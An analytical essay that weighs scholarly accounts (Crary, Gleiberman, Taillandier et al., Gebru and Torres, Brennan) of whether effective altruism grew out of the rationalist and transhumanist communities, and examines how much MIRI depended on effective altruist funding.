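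Crary is probably right that Ord knew of these ideas, but that doesn't show that his own project came from them. He could have read LessWrong every day and still have started Giving What We Can because of Singer. His 2006 paper with Bostrom was about objections to enhancing human intelligence. That is a transhumanist subject, so the paper supports Crary's account of the people Ord associated with, but it is not evidence that he was planning a movement around AI.

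Crary also dates the rationalists too early. She says Yudkowsky started two blogs in the early 2000s, but Overcoming Bias and LessWrong opened years later. The correct dates leave much less time for a rationalist community to have shaped Ord before he started his own organisation.

Crary is right about the age of the ideas. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, and MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" only in 2017. But if coming first cannot show that the Institute was independent, it also cannot show on its own that effective altruism descended from it. Showing descent requires evidence that ideas or people passed from one to the other, and some exists, such as Felicifia's shared members and the LessWrong essay contest. Crary concedes, however, that effective altruism "wasn't AI-oriented" when it began.

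Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes a much bolder claim and draws on far more documents in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). She describes watching the movement online for four years without taking part. She collected over 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them. About a quarter came from three forums: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. The rest included organisations' websites, tax forms, grant databases, strategic plans and web pages their owners had since deleted.

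She did not interview members because the Centre for Effective Altruism advises them to consult it before speaking to journalists, and she expected people to be more candid on their own forums. This is sensible, and public posts from 2009 are better evidence of what people thought then than interviews ten years later. But she gave priority to posts by leaders and highly involved members, who were probably more interested in AI than the average person who had taken a pledge.

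Gleiberman found that the effective altruism movement told the general public about malaria nets and other proven help for the poor, while its core members discussed AI and human extinction among themselves. Phrases such as "doing good" covered both. In the second paper, *Doing Transhumanism Better*, Gleiberman goes further and calls the movement a Trojan horse for transhumanism. She says its founders belonged to an online subculture that had formed in the mid-2000s around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, de Grey and the philosopher David Pearce.

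Her evidence for continuity is strong, and it is hard to believe after reading her papers that effective altruists came to AI by accident or only recently. Besides the Institute's 2002 appeals, she cites a strategy paper from the same year by James Hughes, a transhumanist who wanted the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots". Hughes argued that transhumanists would win more support if they stressed safety, fairness and the role of government. She also compares the Extropians' published goals with the projects that the FTX Future Fund, a large effective altruist grantmaker, was promoting in 2022, and finds them strikingly alike.

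These documents are not enough to support the claim of a deliberate disguise. Hughes was advising transhumanists seven years before Giving What We Can opened, so his paper cannot show what Ord or MacAskill intended. Gleiberman's account of the founders also fits GiveWell poorly, because GiveWell's founders came from finance and were looking for good places to donate.

One of Gleiberman's main pieces of evidence is a remark MacAskill made in 2012. He wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering, then "hear, take seriously, and often are convinced by" the arguments about extinction. This describes people changing their minds after hearing an argument, but it could also describe a recruiter pleased that the other causes are drawing people in. Telling the two apart would require evidence that the founders already cared more about AI when they campaigned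 on poverty, and that they hid it. MacAskill made his remark in public, and Gleiberman herself describes the AI agenda as "hidden in plain sight", which makes it less likely that the founders were concealing it.

Her evidence that the movement managed its public image is stronger for later years. She lists more than a dozen guides on how members should explain effective altruism to newcomers, colleagues or journalists, most of them from 2015 or later. By then the movement had good reason to worry about how talk of AI sounded to strangers, and leading with poverty may well have been a tactic for some organisers. But a tactic from 2018 is weak evidence of why people founded Giving What We Can in 2009.

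### The Oxford founders and global poverty

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) does draw on interviews. It combines three studies of effective altruist causes: tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. The AI safety study included 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, transhumanism and existential risk research, and the team added 15 more. Apolline Taillandier had commented on an early version of *Doing Transhumanism Better*, so she knew the argument for a disguise.

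One effective altruist told the team that the movement was at first "to a large extent about scaling up existing global poverty interventions". Another said that the founders of its different parts had no professional training in their causes, and listed hedge-fund people at GiveWell, philosophers at Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky, who had left school early, in AI safety. Together, the answers describe a movement that started with poverty and had several separate origins. People inside a movement have reason to describe its origins favourably, but these accounts fit what the organisations were doing at the time.

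Taillandier and colleagues also interpret the later move towards AI differently, as part of a long-running dispute between two ideals of philanthropy. Supporters of one expect steady progress from expert use of proven technology, while supporters of the other take a chance on breakthroughs and radical change. On this reading, people argued openly about which causes should come first, and priorities shifted towards AI.

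MacAskill's recollections partly support both sides. In an interview about his 2022 book, he recalled attending five-hour seminars on the effects of superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute while he was helping to build Giving What We Can. He put his time into Giving What We Can because it was making progress and he thought one more person could do little about AI. He also remembered Ord arguing with people on LessWrong who thought the focus on global health was a mistake. Ord answered that Giving What We Can was at least doing something.

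This confirms Crary's guess that the Oxford founders knew the arguments about AI from early on. But if MacAskill's memory is accurate, they chose to work on poverty anyway, and Ord defended that choice to the people whose agenda he was supposedly hiding. Karnofsky's behaviour is even harder to reconcile with the Trojan horse theory, because in 2012 he publicly advised donors not to give to the organisation that Gleiberman places near the centre of the scheme.

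The Institute's circle is still relevant to effective altruism's origins. MacAskill has described the movement as the confluence of GiveWell, LessWrong and Giving What We Can, which is close to Anthis's list of founding communities. A commenter on *Focusing on helping the worst-off instead of empowering the best* named much the same three and thought GiveWell was the most "loadbearing". If these accounts are right, effective altruism grew out of several communities, including the rationalists.

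### Gebru and Torres on a single bundle

In a 2024 paper, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, place both movements in a larger group they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmism is close to Extropianism.) Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies form a single bundle, which has roots in eugenics and drives the race to build general AI. If they are right, rationalism and effective altruism are branches of the same movement, and it makes little sense to ask whether one is independent of the other.

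For the early period, they rely largely on what transhumanists wrote at the time. Globaïa, which summarises their paper letter by letter, lists a 1998 text by Max More, the founder of Extropianism, and mailing-list messages from 1996. Some of those messages show leading members ranking races by intelligence, and others show members worrying that the press would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists or Nazis.

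These messages are good evidence about some of the people on that list. The Institute's founders came from the same small community, since Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins through an Extropian list. The inference weakens with each later letter of the acronym. A student who pledged a tenth of their income in 2010 because of Singer may never have heard of More, and messages from 1996 cannot show what that student believed.

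In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan grants that the label captures something real. Brennan's example is Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are to blame for deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that our descendants should spread to other stars. An outsider who did not know these assumptions would find their disagreement baffling. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on.

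Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and some who work on preventing engineered pandemics also donate a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between causes that mostly help people now and causes that mostly help people later. Even *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey that ties effective altruism to transhumanism and AI industry interests, describes the movement as "not monolithic".

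Brennan sympathises with the movements and spends most of the essay on whether they are dangerous rather than where they came from. The distinction between an assumption and a creed is still the right one for judging independence. Republicans and Democrats share ideas about elections, but they have separate members, donors and aims. Rationalists and effective altruists could likewise share assumptions about AI and remain two movements. How separate they were depends on their people and money, which a list of beliefs leaves out.

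### MIRI without effective altruist money

The clearest test of the Institute's financial independence is what would have happened to it after 2012 if effective altruists had given it nothing. We can't know for certain, but the accounts narrow down the answer.

The Institute would probably have survived the first few years without effective altruism. It ended 2012 with a surplus despite Karnofsky's advice not to donate, and its yearly spending then grew by about half before Open Philanthropy's first grant. But individual effective altruists were giving by 2014, so some of this growth happened with their support. Muehlhauser had also worked on MIRI's relations with the movement, and if the movement hadn't existed, he would presumably have spent that effort on other donors.

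The contributor totals that MIRI publishes are the best guide to the whole period. The table groups some of the largest contributors and adds the anonymous gift of 2021. Some totals include matching money that a donor's gifts attracted.

| Group | Contributors and totals |
|---|---|
| Clearly effective altruist | Open Philanthropy, $15.9 million; Long-Term Future Fund, $0.8 million |
| Hard to place | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $3.4 million; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, $1.1 million; Future of Life Institute, $0.4 million |
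| Gave before 2012 | Jaan Tallinn, $1.6 million; Thiel Foundation, $1.6 million; Edwin Evans, $0.6 million; Richard Schwall, $0.6 million |
| Cryptocurrency donors | Anonymous donor, $15.6 million in 2021; Vitalik Buterin, $5.4 million; Jed McCaleb, $0.8 million |

The cryptocurrency donors gave more than the clearly effective altruist ones, and MIRI lists the anonymous donor, who had also given in 2018, above Open Philanthropy among its largest contributors. Evans, a donor since 2004, has now given nearly $640,000. He is perhaps the best example of a donor whose support began independently of effective altruism and continued through several changes in the Institute's plans. But he, Schwall, Tallinn and Thiel together have given about $4.5 million over two decades, less than MIRI spent in 2020 alone.

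MIRI said in its December 2025 appeal that support received in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve after spending about $7.1 million that year, similar to its spending in other recent years. Open Philanthropy's grants of 2019 and 2020 totaled $10.4 million, so without them MIRI would have run out of money at about the end of 2025, if everything else had stayed the same.

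If MIRI had not received the grants, other things would have changed too. It could have made up for the lost money by spending $1.7 million less in each of the six years from 2020, a cut of about a quarter. It could also have asked for money sooner. In late 2024, MIRI dropped plans for a fundraiser because it had just over two years of reserves. Without the 2020 grant, it would have had little more than one year of reserves and would almost certainly have held the fundraiser.

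Other donors might also have given more or less without Open Philanthropy's grants, and it is hard to say which. Some may have held back because Open Philanthropy was already giving so much, and would have replaced part of the missing money. Others may have taken its grants as a sign that MIRI was worth funding, particularly after the favourable review of 2017, and would have given less without them. The movement also sent MIRI readers, applicants and critics, whose value does not appear in any accounts.

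So MIRI would probably have survived without effective altruist money, but it would have been noticeably smaller, especially between 2017 and 2021. That is a weaker kind of dependence than the machine-tool firm's. This conclusion applies only to MIRI, and Lightcone has had a harsher test since Good Ventures withdrew from the rationalist community in 2024. LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, was still open a year and a half later, when MIRI posted its appeal there.

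MIRI's fundraising in 2025 and 2026 provides a more recent check. Its December drive raised 57 per cent of its $6 million target. The small donors' share would have paid for about three months of work. With the matching money and a later gift from an anonymous donor, apparently another Ethereum investor, MIRI had raised $6.3 million before Moskovitz gave anything. Together with its $10 million reserve, that would have covered two years of planned spending at $8 million a year, which is as much as MIRI tries to keep in reserve. Moskovitz's gift added another 15 months.
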